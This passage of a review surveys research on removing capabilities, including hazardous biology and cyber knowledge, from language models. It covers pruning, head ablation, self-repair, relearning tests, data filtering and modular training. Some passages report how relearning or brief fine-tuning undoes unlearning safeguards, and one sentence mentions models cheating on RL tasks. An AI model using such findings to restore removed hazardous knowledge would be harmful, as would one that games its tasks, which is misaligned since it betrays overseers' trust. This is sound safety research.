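| Dialogue | 82.5% → 0% | 13.6 | 0.413 |
| Language generation | 100% → 77.8% | 50.6 | 0.415 |

Pruning removed maths without measurable harm to other capabilities. Removing common sense lowered the model's average score by nearly a quarter, and trying to remove language generation more than quadrupled its perplexity while barely reducing the target ability. Fu and colleagues describe the results for dialogue and language generation as possible over-removal, because such broad abilities rely on components that many others share. The choice of target is partly at fault, since no method could remove the ability to generate language and leave the rest of a language model intact.

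They also compared SCALPEL with eight ways of locating important components, adding noise to the ten highest-ranked components for each. One task was to identify who receives an object, as in completing "Alice gave a book to" after a sentence about Alice and Bob. SCALPEL lowered accuracy by 43 points and left perplexity at 11.2, while the alternatives lowered accuracy by 18 to 38 points and raised perplexity to between 20 and 210. The comparison favors SCALPEL because it was the only method that took general text into account while making its edit. The comparison also omits selective pruning, which uses retain data too. Still, the results suggest that ranking components by their importance to one task, without checking whether other tasks depend on them, is a poor way to choose what to remove.

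The zeros in the table suggest that the model now prefers the wrong answer. Fu and colleagues define accuracy on the target as how often the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so a model that couldn't tell them apart would score about 50%. The loss as printed allows this preference, since it keeps falling after the wrong answer becomes the more probable one, and in one of their examples the model came to favour the wrong name by 22 percentage points. A model that is reliably wrong still contains the information needed to be right. Foster and colleagues make a similar point about image classifiers, where an answer that is too obviously wrong can reveal what the model was supposed to forget.

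The test sets also had only about 20 to 40 short questions each, so the apparent improvement in spatial reasoning may come from a single question. Losing the ability to choose "honey" over "milk" is weak evidence of losing common sense.

### Switching off a few attention heads

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for capabilities in attention heads. They wanted to find where a capability depends on few parts, rather than to remove it reliably, but the experiment is the same.

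Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. Testing each one alone, removing the most damaging and repeating until five are gone takes 5,120 evaluations. Compressed sensing needs far fewer because it tests random groups. Suppose accuracy falls by 30 points when heads 1 and 2 are off, falls by 30 when heads 2 and 3 are off, and stays the same when heads 1 and 3 are off. Head 2 must be responsible, although nobody tested it alone. With many heads, the researchers fit

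accuracy = b + Σ x_h·m_h + error

where m_h is 1 if head h is off in that test and 0 otherwise, and x_h is the estimated effect of switching it off. The fitting procedure, called Lasso, penalises the total size of the estimates, which pushes most of them to zero. About 100 to 200 evaluations were usually enough.

The table shows the drop in each score, in percentage points, after switching off the five heads with the largest estimated effects. MBPP is a set of short Python problems, and the general score averages four tests, including MMLU.

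| Model | Target | Drop on target | Drop in general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | school maths (GSM8K) | 40.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | school maths (GSM8K) | 60.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Python (MBPP) | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Python (MBPP) | 36.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | swearing | 80.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | rhyming | 18.3 | 2.7 |

Switching off five random heads in Llama lowered its maths score by about 6 points, so the loss of any five heads doesn't explain most of these effects. Switching off the maths heads found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points, so those heads matter for maths beyond GSM8K.

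These trade-offs are better than those selective pruning achieved, but the two studies measured different things. Pochinkov and Schoots scored how well the model predicted each token of code, while Bair and colleagues scored whether it solved a problem. A model that misreads one number will get a sum wrong but can still predict most of the surrounding words. This may have happened in Llama, where removing two heads caused most of the loss. Earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues found that one of these heads mainly attends to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. Without them, the model may retain the ability to add but be unable to identify which numbers to add.

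The method of choosing what to remove also matters. When Pochinkov and Schoots deleted whole heads based on their activity, the removal was much less selective than when they deleted neurons. Bair and colleagues instead chose heads by how much damage switching them off caused.

Their approach assumes that the effects of different heads simply add up, which is false when one head can stand in for another. In the search for Llama's maths heads, each test switched off 2% of the heads. Any given pair would be off together in about one test in 2,500, and the search used only 100 tests, so it would almost certainly miss two heads that back each other up.

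Bair and colleagues also found "universal heads", mostly in the first two layers, that many tasks need. Switching off one of them in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the maths score by 81 points, the code score by 63 and the general score by 38. The search for maths or coding heads sometimes returned universal heads too, because a task depends on them as well as on its specialised heads. The researchers had to filter them out.

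Dangerous knowledge was much harder to localise than maths. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Switching off the five best candidates in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the WMDP biology score only from 72.5% to 72.0%, and the chemistry and cybersecurity scores by about 3 points each.

In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, switching off a single head lowered the WMDP biology score from 64.5% to 23.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and hardly changed the GSM8K score. But the MMLU score also fell to the level of guessing. Bair and colleagues conclude that the head helps the model answer multiple-choice questions about knowledge, whatever the subject. An engineer who checked only WMDP and maths would have mistaken damage to the model's ability to pick A, B, C or D for the removal of hazardous knowledge.

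### Which ideas from the brain survive

Sparing the hubs is the best-supported idea, since removing universal heads or critical neurons does so much damage. A neuroscientist might identify hubs from a scan, but an engineer can't rely on a map of the network alone. The engineer needs to protect any part whose removal harms performance on the retain set, and can find such parts by removing them and measuring the effect.

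The methods that work best all either compare importance for the unwanted capability with importance for everything else, or directly penalise harm to everything else. Targeting the largest weights or the busiest neurons fails because it ranks the hubs first.

Thinning has not really been tested, because SSD removes nearly all of each weight it changes. Milder thinning is unlikely to help remove a capability, since in the brain it seems to preserve function.

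The selective pruning score also partly follows the opposite principle, "use it or lose it", because low activity on general text raises a neuron's score. A network that was given only general text, and gradually lost whatever that text didn't use, would lose the code specialist, whose activity on it is 0.1. It would also lose a neuron for French that was equally inactive on that English text, whereas the ratio spares that neuron if its activity on code is just as low. Infants lose the ability to distinguish foreign consonants through disuse, without anyone choosing which ones, but unlearning needs a target, which only the forget set supplies.

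## Whether a removed capability stays removed

A low score on the forget set right after an edit has several possible explanations. The knowledge may be gone. It may still be in the weights but no longer affect the output, which researchers call suppression. A second copy may survive in a part of the network that the test questions don't activate. Or the network may have lost the knowledge but kept enough related machinery to relearn it quickly.

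Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. An unlearning procedure U has removed this fact from the weights θ if nobody could tell from the new weights whether the true answer was 1948 or 1949:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers can't calculate it for a real model, so they look for signs that the information is still there.

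Networks often show signs of retaining a capability after unlearning. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined the internal representations of image classifiers after twelve unlearning procedures, including SSD. Most of the approximate methods had suppressed the target class without deleting it, and tests of the classifiers' outputs did not detect the difference.

### Backup without retraining

Other parts of a network can compensate for a removed one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues observed this in a language model with 7 billion weights (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They gave it prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and replaced one attention layer's output with the output that layer produced on other prompts. When they did this to layer 18 in one example, layer 20 contributed substantially more to the answer. The compensation was only partial, but it happened immediately,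 without retraining. The model's developers had trained it without dropout, so it hadn't been trained to work with parts missing.

McGrath and colleagues also noticed that some late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and lower it less after an ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that such counterweights explain self-repair in general. Suppose one part adds 3 points to the right answer and a counterweight, which responds to that part, subtracts 1. Deleting the part removes its 3 points, but the counterweight also stops subtracting its 1. The score falls by 2 instead of 3, as if a backup had supplied the missing point.

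A single ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal from the part they were disturbing, in models that judged statements true or false. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal gets weak enough. A counterweight should respond in proportion throughout:

contribution = a + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal (1 is normal and 0 is none), a is a constant, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 downstream units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the response at strengths in between. The researchers had chosen units connected to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion may differ elsewhere in a model.

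Larger models seem to repair themselves less. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They measured each model's preference for Mary over John in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and compared models after ablations that removed 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. The rest of the network restored all of the loss in a model with 410 million weights, but about 0.38 logits of it remained in one with 12 billion.

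Much of the difference came from heads that normally suppress the leading name. The small model had much more of this suppression to release than the large one. In another model, GPT-2 XL, other components contributed more to the repair than these heads did. Those components could be true backups or more suppressors, and only an experiment that varied the signal would show which.

This kind of backup makes a capability harder to remove, but it can't explain why a removed capability returns later, because a forget-set score measured after the ablation already includes the backup's effect. The weights usually have to change again for the capability to return.

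### When retraining teaches the answer

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez pruned a capability from small language models trained to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the models on the original task. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of real names a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

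| Model and neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered nearly all of what it had lost within two epochs. Its representation of place names had moved from the last layer towards the middle, often to neurons that had responded to related words. One neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well.

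This shows that a network can rebuild a capability after losing the neurons most associated with it, but not that any of the old knowledge survived. The models were retrained on the same task, and their original training on it lasted only three epochs, so recovery in two epochs is not remarkably fast. In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did more damage than deleting the place-name neurons, which casts doubt on whether the ranking found the neurons that mattered most.

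### What a fair relearning test needs

A relearning test should reveal what the weights still contain, so the retraining data must not include the answers being tested. Deeb and Roger first made Llama 3 8B unlearn all the facts in a forget set. They then retrained it on 628 of those facts and tested it on 157 others that nobody could work out from the first group. If accuracy on the 157 rises, the weights must still have contained those facts after unlearning.

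They used dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU and questions about hazardous topics from WMDP. They tried three unlearning methods. One trained the model to do worse on the forget set, another trained it on wrong answers, and the third, RMU, pushed the model's internal activity on the forget set in a random direction. They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

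recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning reduced accuracy on other knowledge by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other knowledge to 25%, accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after retraining.

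The 88% figure slightly exaggerates how much knowledge survived, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 42%. Still, 88% is far higher than guessing could produce.

The second requirement is a comparison model that never learned the material, to check whether the retraining data gives the answers away. Deeb and Roger could run this check only with birthdays of made-up people. A model never trained on the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after retraining on some of them, so the facts were close to independent. They had to assume independence for real events.

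The invented birthdays were also easier to remove. After the model learned them in a short extra round of training, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, not far above guessing. An unlearning method that works on facts planted for a test may therefore fail on knowledge from pretraining, the main training on a very large body of text.

The test could also miss facts that remain hidden in a model, each in a separate place. It doesn't work for skills, because a researcher testing whether a model has lost the ability to program would need programming problems that teach nothing about other programming problems.

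In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) find that some published tests re-teach the model, and that results vary considerably from task to task. They conclude that current tests can make unlearning look either better or worse than it is. But re-teaching can't explain every failure, since *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover the forgotten content even when the retraining data is harmless.

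### Copying a model that never learned

For a skill, researchers can instead measure how quickly it returns and compare that with how quickly a model that never had the skill learns it. Lee and colleagues did this with small language models. They trained one on English and Korean, with Korean as the skill to remove, and another of the same design, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle until their outputs were almost indistinguishable, and then trained both on Korean.

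The bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle, although its outputs had shown almost no knowledge of the language. When the researchers instead trained a network with random starting weights to copy the oracle, it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. A second experiment, which tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, had the same result. The faster relearning must therefore come from the inherited weights and not from the outputs.

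One possible remedy is distillation, which means training one network to imitate another. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted skill with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a new network to imitate the suppressed model. The new network learned the wanted behaviour without reusing the old weights. It relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the suppressed model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The benefit was smaller when the unlearning method had worked badly, as RMU did on arithmetic.

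Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN

The method shrinks every weight θ by multiplying it by 1 − α, then adds random noise N, scaled by β. With a higher α, the skill returned more slowly but the repair took longer. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on filtered data, and it needed only 60% to 80% as much computation.

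To test the removal of hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues shrank every weight by a quarter before the repair, without adding noise. This resembles an even thinning of the brain's connections, except that it is meant to damage the network so that the repair has to rebuild much of it. The model relearned the hazardous knowledge more slowly, but its average MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. The researchers suspect they used too little data for the repair.

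*RepSelect* (2026) presents a newer method that edits the existing model. The paper measures how far the probability of the unwanted answer stayed below its original level after relearning. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, that reduction was 4 to 40 times larger than with the best alternative. The reduction can still be small, as on a dataset about animal abuse, where it was 13% per token. The paper notes that this compounds, leaving about 0.1% of the original probability for a 50-token answer (0.87⁵⁰). But that figure applies to one exact wording, and a model can usually give the same information in many others.

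### Models trained on filtered data

For real-world knowledge, Deeb and Roger lacked a comparison model trained without the unwanted material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models in *Deep Ignorance*, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was about 8% of the main training documents. A second version used a classifier on part of the data to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, which weakens the objection that it is impractical at scale, although a list of terms is much less precise than the filtering Lee and colleagues had in mind.

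The filtered models lost no unrelated abilities and substantially resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps are consistently enough to undo safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on harmful topics.

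On the original WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model could do well without knowing any biology. Before testing, the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

Filtering removes knowledge but leaves a model able to use that knowledge when the prompt supplies it. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given a passage containing the answer.

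Later work suggests that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents can improve filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measured how much retraining models needed to match an unfiltered one. Among models with 1.8 billion weights, one trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as much retraining as one that had unlearned with RMU, and one trained with the tokens removed needed 13 times as much. The gap between RMU and filtering widened as models grew.

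In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression during pretraining. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed further training on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

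| Weights in the model | Filtered documents | Filtered documents, then RMU | Filtered tokens | Filtered documents with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression during pretraining multiplied the retraining needed to restore the capability by about 20, so a model can resist retraining more than one that merely never saw the material. Suppression also caused a somewhat larger loss on biology questions than document filtering alone. RMU looks better here than in the token-filtering study because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model that had already trained on filtered documents.

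Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found at 300 million tokens, because the two studies measured different things. A model gets better at predicting medical text as soon as it learns the vocabulary and style, but it needs the facts to answer questions.

### Recovery and the brain analogy

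The brain's later development thins connections but leaves the overall organisation in place. Spare capacity and intact organisation help an artificial network survive damage. Experiments support only part of the suspicion that they also help it recover a capability an engineer has removed.

Leftover weights can speed up recovery, and a healthy, well-organised network doesn't seem to be enough by itself. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the oracle handled English normally but learned Korean slowly. The bilingual model relearned it faster, presumably because it retained remnants of Korean. More heavily damaged models relearned more slowly, which fits this explanation, but their longer repair may also have contributed.

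We can reasonably infer that copying the brain's pattern would make a removed capability easier to recover. A thinned connection keeps more of its old structure than a deleted one, so it should leave more remnants of the capability. None of these relearning studies measured modularity or small-world organisation, so they can't show whether a network's layout affects how fast a capability returns.

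People who lost a first language in childhood can relearn its sounds unusually quickly, and Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, reproduced this in speech-recognition models. They trained models on German, for example, and then only on French, until the models recognized German almost no better than scrambled audio. These models relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on French needed to learn it. Models first trained on English instead of German had almost no advantage, so early experience of a related language wasn't enough. The traces were mostly in the lowest layers, and the advantage shrank when the researchers replaced those layers with ones from a French-only model.

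The comparison with people fails in several ways. The speech models had a fixed size and didn't mature, while a child's brain keeps changing for years after adoption. The models and the adoptees both lost their first language through disuse, not a targeted edit. The human advantage may be confined to sounds. Plantinga and colleagues cite a study of Korean adoptees in Sweden who were better than other Swedish speakers at distinguishing Korean sounds but worse at judging Korean grammar.

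## Training a network so that a capability can be cut out cleanly

Removing an ability from a finished model is hard partly because nothing in training kept that ability separate from the others. An engineer could instead build separable parts first and delete one later, following the order of brain development. According to Cao and colleagues' review, the brain's modules and hubs are in place by birth, years before the thinning that Lim and colleagues measured.

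The parallel with the brain is loose. The brain loses many long axons around birth, so its modules form before the later thinning but not before all of the pruning. The later thinning also leaves every module in place, whereas the engineer wants to delete a whole part of the network.

### Confining what each text can change

When a network trains on a piece of text, almost every weight normally changes a little. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed restricting which weights can learn from which text. In simplified form, the change in one weight is

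change in θ_i = −η · m_i(x) · ∂L(x)/∂θ_i

Here L(x) is the loss on text x, η is the learning rate, and m_i(x) is a mask that the engineer chooses. Training on x updates weight i normally if its mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged if its mask is 0. If the mask for texts about viruses is 1 for the weights of 80 neurons and 0 for all other weights, the whole network still processes those texts, but what it learns from them should collect in the 80 neurons.

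To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues used three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add new neurons with random weights to certain layers.
2. **Route.** Train the network from scratch. On selected tokens from the forget set, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

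One test of gradient routing used a model with 28 million weights that wrote children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the total. When all these stories were labeled, a model trained on data that excluded them was the hardest to retrain on them. When some labels were missing, gradient routing worked better than filtering, even after retraining on 64 forget stories. But gradient routing made the model worse at other stories, and the more text was routed, the worse it got.

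In a larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, the removal was less clean. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on biology texts that accompany the WMDP test (by 1.69). The researchers then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and retrained it on two of the biology texts. The remaining effect was selective but modest, with the loss 0.18 above its original level on biology (about 20% higher perplexity) and 0.03 above it on web text (about 3% higher).

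### Why missing labels do less harm

Routing text has an advantage over filtering it out because labels are never complete, and with a filter, the whole network learns from every unlabelled text.

Cloud and colleagues suggest that routing limits this through "absorption". Once the chosen neurons have learned features from labelled texts, they also become active on similar unlabelled texts and reduce the error there, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. In one experiment, the team routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, that entry was also closely aligned with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento".

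Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured absorption in a successor method, selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves a small part of every layer for the forget data and treats text in three ways:

| Training text | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | whole network | reserved part |
| Labelled as retain data | everything but the reserved part | everything but the reserved part |
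| Unlabelled | whole network | whole network |

After training, the engineer sets the reserved weights to zero. To prepare the network for this deletion, the engineer runs it without the reserved weights on some of the retain data during training. SGTM masks the change in each weight directly, as in the formula above. The earlier method blocked error signals as they passed back through the network, which disrupted other learning and still let some forget data alter the remaining weights.

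The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, and the aim was to remove the model's Spanish. The model had 64 million weights, and SGTM reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer for Spanish. The researchers hid the labels on some of the Spanish text. When a fifth of it (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model ended up as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the part that remained. Among models with 8 million to 64 million weights, the larger ones leaked less.

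Unlabelled Spanish text also produced its strongest updates in the reserved part, as absorption predicts. But the effect may not be general. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used gradient routing to remove cheating on tasks from models with up to 32 billion weights, and found only weak evidence of absorption.

### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

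Shilov and colleagues next trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

The table shows how much less training an ordinary model would need to do equally well on each kind of text. Ideally, the figure is high for biology text and low for all other text.

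| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models have negative figures for other topics because they used the training time saved on biology to learn about those topics instead. SGTM removed the most biology. It damaged neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did, but far more than the weak filter did. On unrelated topics, the SGTM model performed as if about a twentieth of its training had been wasted.

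In a relearning test, the researchers retrained each model until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model. This took 13 million tokens of biology after unlearning with RMU, 85 million after weak filtering, and 92 million after either strict filtering or SGTM. Part of SGTM's resistance to relearning came from its slightly worse general performance. When the team compared it with filtered models that were equally good at general topics, it was about as resistant as weak filtering.

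These results don't quite show a capability being learned and then cut out, because with the settings used for the table, the network was already poor at biology before the deletion. Its shortfall was equivalent to 85% of its training. Only the reserved part could learn from biology articles, and it may have been too small to learn much. In a looser version, the researchers reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology articles change some shared weights as well. Before deletion, the biology shortfall was then only 30%, and the model was almost as good as an ordinary one on other subjects. After deletion, the shortfall rose to 88%. This is better evidence that a network can learn an ability properly and then lose it in one cut, although the looser version removed less biology than either filter.

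### A separate module for each capability

A developer may want to remove different abilities for different users. For example, a vaccine laboratory may need a model that knows virology, while the public version should not. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a method called GRAM for this purpose. It gives every feed-forward layer a large core and several small modules, whose outputs add together:

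output = core(h) + Σ t_i · module_i(h)

Here h is the layer's input, and t_i is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core, and each subject made up 0.25% of the training text.

When the model trains on a virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, and the core learns from it half the time. When the model trains on general text, the core always learns, and a fifth of the time a random module runs too, so that the core works well with or without the modules.

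Letting the core learn some virology is a deliberate weakening of the separation. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often the core learned from the special topics. Going from never to always improved performance on the topics they kept, but also left the model much better at the topics they removed.

The experiments compared GRAM with separate models trained on filtered data and with add-on adapters. An adapter is a small low-rank correction, trained for one subject after a core model has learned everything else. The table shows results for the children's stories, each given as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance. The last row is a method that unlearns a topic after training.

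| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matches filtering in every column. The adapters seem to remove more, but the model that used them was also worse at general stories. The figures for removed topics are high even with filtering because a model can predict most of a story about aliens from its knowledge of other stories. When given a story that opened with a strange whirring noise, GRAM wrote about a small glowing alien with its alien module on and about tiny robots with the module off.

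On the four realistic subjects, GRAM, filtering and adapters performed about equally well, but filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model. GRAM's modules also worked well together, whereas switching on several adapters at once generally made the model worse. One GRAM training run with four modules can therefore produce 16 combinations of abilities.

The methods differed more clearly when Roland and colleagues removed half the labels and trained models with 400 million weights. On the subjects to be removed, GRAM did only as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, while filtering and adapters both matched one that had completed 85%. The researchers had to shrink each module to about an eighth of its usual width to get this result.

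GRAM also allows a direct test of thinning. Roland and colleagues varied t_i between 0 and 1 rather than only switching a module on or off. Performance on the module's subject rose steadily with t_i, while general performance stayed the same. So weakening a part can selectively weaken one ability if training has already gathered that ability into the part, but some of the ability remains when the part is only partly weakened.

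### Making long connections expensive

Gradient routing needs someone to decide what each part will learn. A more brain-like approach is to give a network a reason to form modules by itself. Nerve fibres take up space and energy, so a brain with fewer long connections is cheaper to run. Artificial neurons have no position, but a researcher can assign each one a place and add a penalty to the loss:

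penalty = λ Σ d_ij · |w_ij|

Here w_ij is the weight between neurons i and j, d_ij is the distance between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 4 adds the same penalty as a weight of 2 over a distance of 1, so training keeps a long connection only if it is especially useful.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) used this penalty in *Seeing is Believing* and called the method brain-inspired modular training. They also let neurons swap places during training when that would shorten their connections. Small networks trained this way formed modules visible in a diagram. For instance, a network trained on unrelated formulas split into separate parts.

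Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*, placed 100 recurrent neurons in a three-dimensional box and trained the network to remember the location of a goal and then choose a move towards it. They multiplied each connection's penalty by a measure of how easily signals could pass between its two neurons by any route. The trained networks were both modular and small-world.

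Neither paper tested whether deleting a module would remove one capability and spare the rest, and two findings give reason to doubt that it would. In Achterberg and colleagues' networks, individual neurons carried a mixture of information about the task, so the modules were not cleanly divided by function. Roland and colleagues describe work by Golechha and colleagues, who trained networks with a penalty that encouraged separate clusters. The circuits became smaller, but the clusters did not become more specialised in particular tasks.

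A penalty on long connections influences where connections form, but it doesn't determine which ability ends up in which module. It also doesn't closely match the thinning after age 4, which mostly affected short connections. It is more like the loss of long axons around birth.

### If nobody named the capability in advance

SGTM and GRAM need labels before training starts. This is a serious limitation because developers may discover a dangerous ability only after the model is finished, and retraining a large model is very expensive.

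In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model without naming any subjects for the experts to learn. The model has 14 billion weights, and a router normally chooses 8 of 128 experts for each token. They restricted the router to the same limited pool of experts for all the tokens in a document. Because documents usually stick to one subject, groups of experts came to specialise in subjects such as health or US politics. In a standard model, the groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions and proper names.

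When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy on that subject fell by about one percentage point, compared with about ten in a standard model. They suggest that a developer could also switch off the experts for a risky subject, but they did not test this. Their result shows that a subject's experts are nearly sufficient for it. Removal works only if those experts are also necessary, and the model might still be able to answer using the others.

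Another approach is to move an ability into a new part after training. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, did this with three trained mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, they copied the eight experts with the highest use on hazardous text relative to general text, and weakened the originals. They then trained the models further, letting hazardous text change only the copies and general text change only the original experts, while the router learned to send each kind of text to the matching experts. Finally, they deleted the copies and used a light version of RMU to clean up what remained of the ability.

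On Qwen3.5, which has 35 billion weights, the procedure lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%, not far above guessing. Putting the deleted experts back raised accuracy to 80.8%, so those experts held much of the knowledge. MMLU accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.2% over the whole procedure.

In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered biology accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the clean-up then lowered it to 29.6%. More than half of the drop therefore came from the clean-up, which is ordinary unlearning. The new experts still mattered, because deleting the same number of original experts at random had almost no effect.

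Jin and colleagues also trained the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions. With RMU alone, Qwen3.5's biology accuracy rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. With their method, it rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, though Intern-S2's rose more, from 29.6% to 55.0%. But they kept the removable experts attached during this training and deleted them afterwards, so anything the model relearned could collect in those experts. The result is useful to a developer who wants to keep training a model before releasing it, but it provides little evidence about resistance to an attacker, because someone who downloads the public model does not have those experts.

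### Overlapping knowledge and larger models

Training can confine a capability to a module only if that capability is separable from others. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing one ability may necessarily harm others connected to it, and the experiments support this. Removing biology with SGTM also damaged the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in the overall score, although they contain only 15% of the questions.

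Training with modules still gives the developer more control over this overlap. In GRAM, the developer can choose how much virology the core learns, whereas someone pruning a finished model has to work with whatever overlap training produced. But if the core is good at biology, no setting can guarantee that a skilled user can't reason from it to something dangerous. Shilov and colleagues also expect their models to use hazardous information if someone supplies it in the prompt, as models trained on filtered data do.

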